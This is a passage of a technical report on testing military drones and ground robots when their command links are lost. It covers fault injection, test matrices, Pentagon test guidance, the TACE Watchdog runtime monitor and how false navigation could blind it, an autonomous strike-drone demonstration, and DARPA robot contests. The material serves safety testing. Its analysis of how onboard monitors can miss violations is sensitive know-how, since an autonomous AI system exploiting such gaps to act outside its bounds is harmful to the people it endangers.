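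## Injecting link loss, delay and intermittency in controlled tests

In a controlled test, testers deliberately cut or degrade the link and record what the system does next. Unlike accident investigators, they know exactly when the link failed, and they can repeat the failure after changing the software. However, every method of producing the failure leaves out something that happens to real links.

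### Four ways to degrade a link

The simplest method is to switch off a radio, which needs no special equipment and exercises the real receiver and antenna. If the tester switches off the ground transmitter, the drone stops receiving commands but can still send video. Switching off the drone's own radio cuts both links, and the drone's computer may also register a missing device, which would not happen if a hill blocked the signal. Either way, the link fails instantly, without the minutes of fading in which a real link might drop and recover many times.

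Testers can reproduce a fading link by placing an attenuator, a device that absorbs part of the signal, between a radio and its antenna and gradually turning up the attenuation. In open space, signal strength falls with the square of distance, so every 20 decibels of attenuation has the same effect as moving the radios ten times farther apart. With 40 decibels, a drone 100 meters away receives a signal as weak as one from 10 kilometers.

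Attenuation doesn't reproduce reflections off water, or a wing that blocks the antenna when an aircraft banks. It also imitates jamming poorly, because an attenuator on a shared antenna weakens the signal equally in both directions, while a jammer interferes only with the receivers it can reach. A jammer close to the drone could block every command while the operator still receives clear video.

Software that drops or delays messages gives testers the most control, and organizers of robotics contests have used the same approach to limit contact. A tester can block messages in one direction, messages of one type, or messages sent during the exact second when the autopilot changes mode. If the software bypasses the radios, though, the test omits the several seconds that a real radio may need to reconnect.

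The pattern of losses can matter far more than their total. Suppose a ground station sends one heartbeat a second, the drone declares lost link after five seconds without one, and 10% of heartbeats go missing. If the test software drops heartbeats at random, the drone declares lost link about once every 31 hours. If the same 10% is lost in dropouts with exponentially distributed durations averaging 10 seconds, separated by an average of 90 seconds of good contact, the drone declares lost link about 22 times an hour.

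A constant two-second delay will not set off a 5-second timer, because the heartbeats still arrive one second apart. The drone therefore stays in its normal mode, even though the operator may be unable to steer it. Some networks also store messages during an outage and deliver them afterward, so a drone might receive a two-minute-old order to turn. Test software that only discards messages would not expose this problem.

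Testers can record signal strength, losses and delays on a real route and replay them in later tests. This lets them test every version of the software under the same conditions without guessing the pattern of losses and delays. But the recording doesn't change when the vehicle moves differently. If a drone loses its link behind a ridge and turns for home, it should regain contact once it clears the ridge, while the recording continues with the losses from farther along the original route. Replay is therefore least reliable once the lost-link procedure has changed the route. A model that calculates the signal from the drone's current position can account for the turn, provided its terrain and radio data are accurate.

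### Real aircraft with a simulated radio link

*Using Simulation to Test Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (O'Connor, LeSueur and colleagues, 2015) describes a test setup that combines a position-based model with software blocking. US Army helicopter pilots can control a drone from the cockpit, and the team wanted to test what happens when messages between the two aircraft are lost. Because flight tests of this are expensive and hard to repeat, the team kept a real helicopter and a real drone on the ground in separate laboratories at Redstone Arsenal, Alabama, and fed them flight data as if they were airborne.

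All messages between the aircraft passed through equipment that could calculate losses from terrain, weather and radio performance, block messages on the testers' instructions, or do both. The team defined three kinds of blocking:

| Filter | What it blocks | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Timed | Everything, in a repeating pattern such as 5 seconds blocked, 2 open, 3 blocked and 5 open | Testing intermittency |
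| Message type | Every message of one type, or every second or *n*th one | Finding messages the system cannot do without |
| Message type plus | A chosen message and everything for a set time after it | Cutting the link at a critical step |

The last filter is closest to a real interruption. The radio link duplicates messages and splits them across several packets, so interference is unlikely to remove only a single message. Blocking one message is still a quick way to find faulty logic, such as a missing confirmation that leaves each aircraft waiting for the other.

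The aircraft lost contact instantly when simulated mountains blocked the line of sight. As they flew out of radio range, only some messages arrived, and the helicopter pilots said the controls seemed sluggish. A lost-link timer would probably expire in the first case but might keep resetting in the second.

The test equipment also caused failures. In an early setup, a stand-in for the helicopter answered the drone's health messages at the wrong rate, so the drone dropped the link. Later, extra video traffic overloaded a network device, and the two aircraft could not complete a handover because some messages were lost. The team solved both problems by rearranging the networks. Testers who lose a link unexpectedly therefore have to rule out their own equipment before blaming the aircraft.

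O'Connor and colleagues do not report the number of trials or any failure rates, so the paper is evidence that the method works, but not that the aircraft cope well with lost messages. The team also left the link between the drone and its ground station intact, so the tests covered the loss of a second controller but not the loss of all control.

### Measuring a real link at sea

Replays and radio models need measurements from real equipment. *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy* (Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements for uncrewed boats, collected partly to help designers choose a timeout. The researchers put one radio on the shore at Norfolk, Virginia, and another on a vessel that stopped at 14 distances between 0.1 and 7 miles. At each distance they ran two measuring programs at six data rates each, for 168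 runs in total.

The link lost about 0.002% of packets at every distance when carrying 5 to 100 kilobytes per second, the rates typical of heartbeats and commands. It lost more under heavier traffic, such as video. At 500 kilobytes per second, losses stayed under 1% within the first mile but reached nearly 5% at 7 miles, where a cargo ship briefly blocked the line of sight. The link's maximum throughput was 45 to 48 megabits per second close to shore, about 20 between 3 and 6 miles, and 2.29 at 7 miles.

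The paper's abstract gives these results by packet size, with negligible loss up to 100 bytes and growing loss at 500 bytes or more. The detailed results are by data rate, so a designer cannot tell from them whether large packets are lost more often because of their size or because the link is busy.

The 0.002% loss rate comes from runs of only 20 seconds, which were too short to measure a gap of a minute. At one heartbeat a second, that rate would remove one heartbeat in 50,000, or about one every 14 hours. If losses were independent, the five consecutive losses needed to reach ArduPilot's default 5-second timeout would practically never happen. But in heavy-load tests at 7 miles, the measuring program hung for over a minute or lost its connection completely.

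The conditions were also close to ideal, with calm water, light winds and a stationary vessel. The antennas stood about eight and nine feet above the water, which puts the radio horizon at roughly eight miles, so waves could easily have shortened the usable range. Saglam and colleagues plan to test moving boats and partly blocked signals. To set a timer, designers would also need runs lasting hours and a record of each gap's length.

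### A matrix of 60 cases

Testers also have to decide when to break the link. If they cut it at random moments during a six-hour flight, only one cut in 180 would fall within a two-minute landing. Testers can use a test matrix to cover every phase. For example, a matrix of six mission phases (launch, transit, search, attack, return and recovery), five link conditions (command link lost, return link lost, both lost, delayed and intermittent) and two satellite navigation conditions (available and denied) has 60 cases.

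Losing the link is usually least risky in transit, when the aircraft has height, time and empty space around it and can safely wait a minute for the link to return. A drone that loses its link at launch and climbs at 500 feet per minute would be only 500 feet up when a 60-second timer ran out and it declared lost link. It might not yet have a usable return point, which is one possible explanation for the Shadow that ended up in Colorado.

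During an attack, the lost-link timer may be longer than the time left before impact. A munition that loses contact 1,500 meters from its target and flies at 100 meters per second arrives 15 seconds later. With a 60-second timer, its lost-link procedure would never start. A 5-second timer would start the procedure with 1,000 meters left to turn away. During recovery, an action that is safe in the air can be wrong on a runway or a ship's deck, as the Reaper accident in Kuwait showed.

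All 60 cases belong in simulation first, because simulated crashes are cheap. Live tests are most useful where the result depends on things that simulators reproduce badly, such as real radios, gusts near the ground or a moving deck. They also need a tolerable worst outcome. One reasonable division is:

| Phase | Also run live, navigation available | Also run live, navigation denied | Simulation only |
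|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Both links lost | None | 9 cases |
| Transit | All five link conditions | Both links lost | 4 cases |
| Search | Both links lost | None | 9 cases |
| Attack | Both links lost | Both links lost | 8 cases |
| Return | Both links lost | Both links lost | 8 cases |
| Recovery | All five link conditions | None | 5 cases |

This puts 17 cases in the air and leaves 43 in the simulator. Transit is flown under all five link conditions because it is the safest phase for checking that simulated link faults resemble real ones. Recovery is also flown under all five because contact with the ground or a deck is hard to model. In every live case without navigation, both links are lost too, since an enemy with jammers would probably attack navigation and communications together. The attack runs would use an inert warhead on a closed range.

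Each case needs many runs. Cutting the link at 20 different moments, for five lengths of time at each, turns 60 cases into 6,000 runs. At ten minutes per run, that is 1,000 hours of simulated flight, which 20 computers simulating in real time would finish in just over two days. Even flying each live case only three times would take 51 flights, and three successes out of three would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

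Live flights are therefore better for checking the simulator than for estimating failure rates. If the simulated drone declares lost link after 60 seconds and the real one takes 90, the other simulated results become doubtful too. For this comparison, testers need to record when the last valid message arrived, when the system declared lost link, what it did next, how far it strayed outside its bounds and when an operator regained control. They also need 12 runs with a healthy link, one for each combination of phase and navigation, to establish normal behavior.

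A team that can run only 30 cases could test each pairing of phase and link condition once, alternating between navigation available and denied. Those 30 cases would cover every pair of conditions but miss half of the three-way combinations. Even the full matrix leaves out other faults. The Reaper that crashed in May 2017 might have passed all 60 cases if they were run with a current emergency mission on board. Running each case with both a current and an outdated mission would double the matrix to 120.

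In live tests, the tester needs a separate safety link to rescue the drone, and that link must not carry heartbeats that the autopilot counts as contact with its operator. Disabling the drone's satellite receiver is an easy way to deny navigation, but it doesn't reproduce the misleading or partial signals that a jammer may cause. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends better imitations of enemy jammers that target satellite navigation and data links. It also wants mobile equipment on test ranges to record radio signals so that analysts can reconstruct them afterward. Without such a record, a team may not know whether the drone missed a working signal or the signal never reached it.

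### Lost-link aircraft in recorded traffic

Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA studied how much trouble an aircraft on a lost-link route would cause near a busy airport. Testing this in flight would be too dangerous, so they simulated 99 flights of an uncrewed Cessna cargo plane into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among about 4,700 real flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022.

The flights used nine routes, with 11 aircraft spaced ten minutes apart on each. Four were normal routes, one from each corner of the Dallas–Fort Worth airspace, and four followed existing lost-link guidance. The ninth was a more cautious detour for aircraft from the southeast. For each flight, the team counted the other aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and either 3 or 5 nautical miles horizontally. The team's standard is 3 nautical miles near the airport and 5 elsewhere.

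| Arriving from | Route | Median aircraft within 5 nautical miles | Median aircraft within 3 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | Normal and lost-link (identical) | 4 | 3 |
| Southwest | Normal | 6 | 2 |
| Southwest | Lost-link | 4 | 3 |
| Northeast | Normal | 6 | 3 |
| Northeast | Lost-link | 4 | 3 |
| Southeast | Normal | 7 | 5 |
| Southeast | Lost-link | 8 | 6 |
| Southeast | Lost-link, cautious detour | 4 | 3 |

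The worst route followed the existing guidance from the southeast, which sent the aircraft straight over Dallas–Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The detour around the busy airspace halved the median. A route that is simple and predictable for controllers can still force them to move a lot of traffic.

From the southwest, the lost-link route was better than the normal one at 5 nautical miles and worse at 3, so the choice of metric can change which procedure looks safer. Results also varied between flights on the same route, from zero conflicts to eight in the most extreme case. Time spent near the airport explained part of this variation, but total flight time hardly mattered. Each route had only 11 flights, all on one morning of mild weather, so a difference of one aircraft is weak evidence.

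Because the recorded aircraft could not react, the counts roughly indicate the number of aircraft that controllers or other pilots would have had to move, not the number of collisions. The team also assumed a total and permanent loss of contact and gave each lost-link aircraft its route in advance. The study tested the consequences of a procedure, but not whether an aircraft would detect the loss or start the procedure correctly, so it could not have found a timing fault like the Fire Scout's.

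### What Pentagon guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets rules for the operational testing of autonomous systems and systems that use artificial intelligence. Testers must combine live systems with virtual and constructive simulation so that they can safely explore failures and how well a system works in "degraded states". Test strategies must include simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions, and test plans must account for surroundings that could push the system outside its expected bounds. Test organizations must also support ways to return a fielded system to a safer mode if it performs badly.

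These requirements fit lost-link testing well, but the manual doesn't mention losing a command link or define a degraded state. Its examples of what might push a system out of bounds are poisoned data and hallucinations (nonsensical or unfounded output from an AI model). A test team could probably satisfy the manual's wording without cutting the link. It refers to several other manuals, including one on survivability, and these may add more specific requirements.

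The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives advice on failure path testing, which means deliberately following the sequences of events that could make a system fail. It lists "network failures or slow responses" among the conditions to simulate. It advises testers to then check that the system recovers or falls back in a controlled way, to automate these tests where possible, and to repeat them after code changes.

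The same list includes database failures and memory shortages, and the guidebook cites a general software engineering textbook for further reading. Its advice on failure paths does not specify how long an outage should last, which mission phases to cover or what counts as a pass. The guidebook is also explicitly not a directive, so programs don't have to follow it. A testable requirement would be much more specific. For example, it might require the aircraft, in every phase of flight, to declare lost link between 30 and 35 seconds after the last valid message and then stay within two kilometers of its stored route.

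There is no sign that the Pentagon has revised either document. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists changes up to April 2026 and shows no new version of either. This is weak evidence, because the log has no entries between February 2025 and January 2026 and so omits the guidebook's publication. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, called on the department to update its testing policies to support modernization.

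Outsiders may find it harder to learn whether programs run link-loss tests at all. Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon is ending its public weapons testing reports and cutting its independent test office. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. The office's early warning about the Fire Scout's command link came from a public assessment.

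## Monitoring whether an unsupervised system stayed within bounds

After cutting the link, testers need to judge whether the system stayed within its intended bounds, which requires limits precise enough for a computer to check. They also need a way to stop the test before anyone gets hurt, which makes it harder to find out what the system would have done alone.

### Turning a written limit into a measurement

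Nobody can check an instruction such as "stay over the range" until someone has written down where the range ends. Here is how testers might turn four written limits for an invented drone into checks:

| Written limit | Check | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stay over the test range | Every recorded position is inside a polygon drawn on the map | Shortest distance to the polygon's edge |
| Be back within six hours | The drone lands no later than six hours after takeoff | Time left at landing |
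| Keep clear of other aircraft | The distance to any other aircraft is never below 150 meters | Closest approach minus 150 meters |
| Release nothing while out of contact | The release circuit has no power from the last valid message until an operator retakes control | Number of arming steps still to go |

The margin measures how close the drone came to breaking the limit. For a boundary, the margin of a whole flight is its smallest value at any moment:

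*M* = min *d*(*t*)

Here *d*(*t*) is the distance to the boundary at time *t*, which is negative when the drone is outside. A drone that stays two kilometers from the boundary for six hours but is five meters from it for one second has a margin of five meters.

If a test recorded only a pass or fail, a flight that nearly left its permitted area would look the same as one that never came within a kilometer of the edge. Recording the margin, or how close the drone came to the boundary, can also give an early warning. If margins shrink after a software update, engineers have a reason to investigate before the drone crosses a boundary.

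A forbidden action is harder to measure this way, because the drone either releases its load or doesn't. Counting the arming steps a drone completes at least distinguishes one that never began the sequence from one that stopped just before finishing it.

The record also has to be precise enough to support the margin testers report. If two drones fly toward each other at 20 meters per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 40 meters every second. If testers log positions once a second, the drones could miss each other by a meter while the log never shows them less than 20 meters apart. When the margin is smaller than the possible error, testers should report the result as inconclusive.

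### How the Johns Hopkins watchdog takes over

A runtime monitor checks during the flight whether the system is staying within bounds, and can override it. The monitor checks the real aircraft but only on the flight in progress, whereas a model checker covers every run of a simplified model.

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built such a monitor, with Pentagon funding, as part of a test system called TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments). *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes its design and first flights, and *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes later flights.

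Before a flight, the test manager enters the limits and chooses a response to each violation, such as flying to a loiter point. During the flight, an onboard program called the Watchdog reads the aircraft's telemetry, receives information about its surroundings from a ground station, and compares both with the limits. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and sends commands directly to the autopilot. The test director can then resume the test, repeat it under slightly different conditions or move on to another. The director or the range safety officer can also add a no-go area during the flight.

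The Watchdog is on board, so it can act without a link to the ground, and Scheidt and colleagues designed it to handle losing that link. When the link is working but crowded, TACE sends safety messages first, so an emergency stop waits for at most one other message.

The US Navy's Atlantic Test Range asked for a geofence display to help an operator on the ground, with no extra processor on the aircraft. This is simpler and easier to install, but a monitor on the ground cannot check a drone if its return link fails, or correct it if the command link fails.

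In both papers, the Watchdog responds only after the aircraft has broken a limit, so testers have to set that limit inside the boundary the aircraft must not cross. Suppose a drone flies straight at the edge of a range at 20 meters per second. It covers 10 meters if the Watchdog takes half a second to react, and another 71 meters while turning away at a 30-degree bank. If its position estimate may also be off by 5 meters, the limit needs to be at least 86 meters inside the edge. With a 10-meter-per-second wind blowing toward the edge, that distance grows to about 155 meters. On a range one kilometer square, a strip that wide on every side would leave the drone less than half the area.

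### The flights at Aberdeen and Edwards

The first flights took place at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. The team ran a small drone called a Unicorn, along with a radio-controlled rotorcraft and a ground vehicle, through scenarios designed to make the drone's autonomy software break its limits. These limits covered where the drone could fly, how close it could come to other real vehicles and how steeply it could bank. The team also checked whether ground controllers could take command at any time. In one scenario the drone came too close to real test vehicles and then steered away from them, while also interacting with a simulated vehicle.

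Combining real and simulated vehicles in this way is called live, virtual and constructive testing. It lets testers simulate crowded airspace around a drone without putting other aircraft at risk.

At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the team ran ten scenarios with a small hand-launched aircraft called the Lynx. In one scenario, two Lynx searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and sent its position to the other, which flew over to help and came closer than the rules allowed. The Watchdog then made both aircraft abandon the target and fly to separate loiter points. Other scenarios covered boundaries, the aircraft's own limits and the loss of a link.

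Scheidt and colleagues conclude that TACE provides "guaranteed safe testing", a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. Neither paper gives the number of violations, how far the aircraft went past each limit or how long the Watchdog took to respond. The 2015 paper refers readers to a separate final report for detailed results. If each of the ten Edwards scenarios was a single trial and the Watchdog succeeded every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

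The testers provoked the violations on purpose, so the flights provide evidence about the Watchdog but don't show how often the software it monitored would break a limit in ordinary use.

### Why a drone with a safety link is not fully cut off

Range staff are reluctant to fly an aircraft they cannot stop. Lutz and colleagues describe direct control over the aircraft's normal command link as a "required option". A drone in such a test may behave as if it had lost contact, but its radio is still receiving, and a person can still take control of it.

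Leaving the safety link connected during a test can affect the result even if the link carries no heartbeats that the software could count as contact. The software may depend on the link in a way nobody has noticed, perhaps by waiting for an acknowledgment before it moves to the next task, and the test would not reveal this dependence.

TACE's ground station sends the drone data about the simulated vehicles its sensors are supposed to detect, so the autonomy software receives information by radio throughout the test. If the radio fails, the simulated world may stop updating.

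At Edwards, the team treated the loss of a link as a violation that the Watchdog should respond to. That is sensible for range safety, but if the Watchdog takes over as soon as the link fails, the testers never see what the autonomy software would have done on its own. Lutz and colleagues do not specify which link failed or how the aircraft responded. In 2018, they still planned to test TACE's ability to simulate denied communications and satellite-navigation jamming.

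When a monitor intervenes, it ends the test before anyone can see whether the system would have crossed the boundary. Suppose a drone makes 100 flights without its normal link, the Watchdog stops eight of them at the inner limit, and the drone never reaches the real boundary. Without the Watchdog, the drone might have crossed the boundary on anywhere from none to all eight of those flights, so its violation rate would have been between 0% and 8%. Moving the inner limit closer to the boundary would narrow that range, but it would also leave the Watchdog less room to save the drone.

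The problem grows with the number of aircraft. In trials of cooperating drones, such as those in DARPA's CODE program, rescuing one drone also changes the situation for the others.

### The ALMA trial in Sweden

A Swedish trial in January 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a drone was operating on its own. Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up* reports that BAE Systems Bofors, an arms maker, presented ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) that month as a concept it was developing with startups and technology firms.

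TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a demonstration in which an ALMA drone searched a snow-covered range, found several objects and ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and pressed a button to start the mission, but nobody intervened after that. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

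Both outlets report that a pilot was ready to take over. TechRadar adds that the drone stayed connected throughout, while Tom's Hardware reports that it completed the mission without needing communication. Both accounts can be true, because a drone can have a working link and not use it.

Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup, supplied the onboard AI. *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, on Scaleout's website, describes the ALMA demonstration as full autonomy without reliance on "continuous radio links for flight path adjustment". Even if the drone didn't need a continuous link to steer, the link may still have been on.

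Scaleout's February 2026 post, *From Detection to Autonomous Action*, describes a drone at Karlskoga, Sweden, that found and pursued a target with no network connection and no operator in the loop. The post does not mention a standby pilot or a safety link.

This may have been a different flight. The post never names ALMA, and its list of target types includes a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle but no engineering vehicle. Tom's Hardware treats it as a separate demonstration.

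The February post is also promotional, and some of its claims are questionable. It places the drone deep in the Swedish Arctic, but Karlskoga is about 800 kilometers south of the Arctic Circle. It also describes a flight without GPS assistance but lists GPS drift among the sources of error, which suggests that the drone was using satellite navigation.

If TechRadar is right about the connection, the ALMA trial is reasonable evidence that the drone could find, rank and strike a target without steering commands from a person. Because the link was never lost, the trial doesn't show whether the drone would then have continued its attack, held its position or flown home. To find out, the testers could repeat the flight and cut the link at 200 seconds, just as the search ends and the attack begins.

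The public accounts also don't give the drone's limits on area, time and target, or its margins. For the target, one useful margin would be the gap between the engineering vehicle's score and that of the next object on the list. A narrow gap would mean a slightly different camera angle might have sent the explosive somewhere else.

The check would have to continue until release. The software described in Scaleout's February post keeps updating its ranking of targets and can switch to a higher-scoring one mid-mission without human approval. A drone with such software might therefore attack something its operator had never seen.

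### Getting closer to a real loss of contact

Testers can reduce these problems by separating the safety link from everything under test. At Aberdeen, the drone had one radio for TACE and another for its ordinary ground station, so testers could in principle switch off the ground station radio and keep the TACE radio on. At Edwards, the team ran the Watchdog and the autonomy software on two separate small computers, so a crash in one would not disable the other. Testers can also load the simulated vehicles onto the aircraft before takeoff, so the safety radio carries only a stop command.

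They should then check that the separation works. They can record every message that reaches the autonomy software and look for any that came from the safety side. They can also run the same mission in a simulator with the safety link removed. If the drone behaves differently, the autonomy software was not fully isolated.

Two computers may still rely on the same sensors. The Watchdog uses the aircraft's own telemetry to detect violations, so if a jammer feeds the aircraft a false position, the Watchdog may register it as inside the range when it is outside. Suppose the autonomy software breaks a limit on one flight in 50 and the Watchdog misses one violation in 100. If these failures are independent, an uncorrected violation occurs on one flight in 5,000. But if false navigation also makes both fail on one flight in 1,000, the rate rises to about one in 830, and the shared sensor accounts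 for five-sixths of those violations.

A range radar or a ground camera can measure where the drone went without relying on the drone's reports, so it keeps working after the return link fails. When the Army's Shadow drone flew from Arizona to Colorado, outside radar data revealed a turn that its operators had missed. But radar and cameras cannot show why a drone turned, and a low-flying drone may disappear behind a hill.

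Testers need an onboard log to learn why a system made a decision. Scheidt and colleagues distinguish black-box testing, which records what the system did, from white-box testing, which examines why. TACE could do black-box testing in 2015, but white-box testing was still under development, and in 2018 Lutz and colleagues were still planning to explore it. A useful log would record the software's estimate of its position, the options it considered and the limits it checked before choosing.

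The log may be lost with the aircraft. One safeguard is to transmit it when contact returns, which Scaleout tried in a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force. According to Tom's Hardware, the company degraded and then cut the connection to a computer in Uppsala. The computer kept analyzing images and storing its detections, and sent the stored data when the link came back. The demonstration used a computer in a laboratory rather than one on a drone.

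The computer also sent its heartbeats and critical alerts first and its telemetry last, which suits people who urgently need to know whether the machine is working. But in a test of whether a drone stayed within bounds, a drone that regained contact for ten seconds and then crashed might have sent its heartbeats and none of its positions.

Testers can also avoid some interventions by drawing a false boundary well inside the real range. The drone treats it as real, while the Watchdog enforces only the outer one. If the drone crosses the false boundary, testers can let it continue and see whether it turns back. They can test separation limits in the same way with simulated aircraft, because a near miss with one does no damage. For a small electric drone on a very large range, testers could limit the battery instead of using a safety link. With five minutes of power at 20 meters per second,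 the drone can fly only six kilometers in still air, though wind could carry it farther.

When the monitor intervenes, the cautious rule is to count the flight as a failure. In the earlier example, that gives a failure rate of 8%, which is probably too high but avoids crediting the software with a recovery it never made. Testers can then load the drone's last recorded state into a simulator and let the autonomy software continue from there. If the drone turns back in nearly every simulated run, the intervention was probably unnecessary. Testers should report the simulation result as a separate estimate, because it depends on how well the simulator reproduces the real aircraft.

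A standby pilot makes it harder to count boundary violations, since pilots differ in how long they wait before taking over. Testers can write down beforehand what the pilot should react to, and record the time and reason for every takeover. Otherwise, a nervous pilot could make a good system look bad, or a relaxed one could make a bad system look good.

### What a run without violations proves

A test without violations is informative only if the system had a chance to break the limit. Suppose a drone makes 100 flights without contact and never leaves its permitted area. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out a violation rate above about 3% for flights like those. But if the drone approached the boundary on only four of them, its violation rate on flights near the boundary could still be as high as 53%. Testers should report how often the system had a chance to break each limit.

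The monitor also has to be working. If a Watchdog reports no violations, the drone may have stayed within bounds, or the Watchdog may have the wrong map. Deliberate violations like those at Aberdeen and Edwards help testers tell the difference, and a few can be repeated before each series of flights. If the monitor catches only half of the violations that testers provoke, and misses unprovoked ones equally often, the 3% bound becomes about 6%.

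Measuring how close a system came to its boundary can give more information than counting violations. Suppose that over 30 flights a drone's smallest distance from the boundary averages 60 meters, with a standard deviation of 20 meters. If evaluators record only that all 30 flights passed, they can rule out only violation rates above about 10%. But if the distances follow a normal distribution, the boundary is three standard deviations from the average, and the drone would cross it about once in 740 flights.

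This estimate depends on the assumption that the distances follow a normal distribution, which is a fair description of the effects of gusts and small steering errors. It would not predict that an outdated home point would send the drone straight across the boundary, because the earlier distances would show no sign of that error.

What a clean run with a monitor on board means also depends on whether the monitor will stay there in service. Lutz and colleagues suggest that TACE could be a foundation for safety systems on fielded aircraft as well as on test ranges. If the Watchdog stays, the test covers the aircraft and Watchdog together, and an intervention that keeps the aircraft inside the boundary is a safety success even if the mission fails. If the Watchdog comes off after testing, the same intervention shows that the software relied on a safeguard it will not have in service.

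## Ground-robot competitions and trials with restricted communications

A ground robot is easier than a drone to test without a safety link because it can stop when something goes wrong, and inside a closed tunnel it cannot reach populated areas. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has taken advantage of this in contests where robots worked with a poor link or none. Armies have also tried ground robots with soldiers in forests and jungle, but they publish far fewer measurements.

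### Why ground robots lose contact

A drone usually has a clear line of sight to a ground antenna or a satellite, but a ground robot can lose its line of sight by turning a corner. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) lists tunnels, shielded rooms and thick reinforced concrete among the obstacles that can make a stable radio link impossible. *ACHORD* (2022) reports tests of six robots in a Kentucky limestone mine, where rock columns 20 meters thick blocked the line of sight.

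Distance is a poor guide to whether a ground robot will keep its link. A robot may respond well from several kilometers away across open fields but lose contact just inside a building.

Large messages tend to fail first. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes a field study in which 5 GHz signals passed poorly through walls. With one of the methods the team tried, small messages such as speed commands worked well, but images and 3D scans arrived only when the robot was in line of sight. The operator can then still drive the robot but cannot see where it is going, as when the return link is lost.

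When a hill or wall blocks the link, a robot that reverses along its own tracks should soon reach a place where the link worked, because the obstacle, unlike a jammer, stays where it is. At one meter per second with a 5-second link-loss timer, the robot has to back up only about five meters. A robot that stops instead will stay in the dead spot, exposed or in the way and unable to receive orders.

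### Rationed bandwidth in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge offered a $2 million prize for a robot that could do emergency work, such as climbing a ladder and closing valves. At its Trials in December 2013, DARPA put a network emulator, a device that imitates a bad connection, between each robot and its operators. According to *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023), the emulator switched between a good and a bad connection every 60 seconds. DARPA changed the scheme for the Finals in June 2015. IWL, the emulator's manufacturer, describes the new scheme in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*.

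| Event | Robot to operators | Operators to robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, good minutes | 1 Mbit/s, 50 ms delay | 1 Mbit/s, 50 ms delay |
| 2013, bad minutes | 100 kbit/s, 500 ms delay | 100 kbit/s, 500 ms delay |
| 2015, outdoor tasks | 300 Mbit/s, plus a slow link of up to 9.6 kbit/s | Slow link only |
| 2015, indoor tasks | 300 Mbit/s in one-second bursts between blackouts of up to 30 seconds, plus the slow link | Slow link only |

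The 2013 scheme affected teams more than expected, and several had not realized that messages queue when the data rate is low. Suppose a robot sends 500 kilobits of video a second throughout a bad minute, and the network stores whatever it cannot yet deliver. By the end of the minute, the newest picture to arrive would be 48 seconds old. The backlog would take 48 seconds to clear after the connection improved, so the operators would see outdated video for most of the good minute too.

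Gill Pratt, who managed the challenge for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that teams coped with the bad connection better than DARPA had expected. He said the top half made substantial progress even during the minutes when the connection was bad. Because he was describing the stronger teams, his account doesn't contradict the report that others struggled.

In 2015, the outdoor tasks included driving a car and climbing stairs. Indoors, the robots turned a valve, cut a hole in a wall, did a surprise task and crossed rubble. Their operators, about a quarter of a mile away, could always send short commands. But during the indoor tasks they received detailed pictures only in one-second bursts, and they did not know when the next burst would come.

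This made step-by-step control very slow. If pictures arrive every 31 seconds and an operator waits for a new one before each command, 100 small commands such as "move forward two inches" take about 52 minutes, while ten larger ones, such as an order to grasp the valve, take about five. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account, explains that DARPA degraded the link to encourage supervised autonomy, in which the robot does the work and a person oversees it. In practice, the robots' software handled walking, arm movements and grasping, while people still made all the high-level decisions, according to Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

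Teams also changed how they sent data. Some made each full set of images and 3D data small enough to send in a third of a second, and sent three sets every second. Any one-second burst would then contain at least two complete sets. Others used small probe messages to detect a burst and then asked the robot for data over the slow link. The team in *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) placed a second computer on the robot's side of the emulator to buffer and relay the robot's data.

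Crowe (2015) reported in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. Poor performance could also have increased data use, since the operators of a stuck robot would probably ask for more pictures.

The 2015 scheme had other weaknesses as a test. Blackouts became shorter during each run and stopped after 45 minutes, so a slow team reached the later tasks with a better link than a fast one. Teams also tailored their software to the one-second bursts, for example by sending data in third-of-a-second pieces, which would have failed if the bursts had lasted only a quarter of a second.

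The command link was not deliberately cut at either event. The robots could wait for a new order whenever they got stuck, so the results provide little evidence about what the robots would have done after declaring lost link.

### Exploring beyond radio range in 2021

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge sent robots completely out of contact with their operators. Its final, in September 2021, took place on a course that combined tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. DARPA designed the course to obstruct radio signals.

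Under DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), the robots had 60 minutes in the deciding run to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mock survivors. Each team could submit 45 reports, so it could make five mistakes and still report every object. Only one person, the supervisor, could direct the robots by radio, and DARPA warned teams not to count on driving them by hand. The winning team used several control computers in earlier rounds but only one in the final, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

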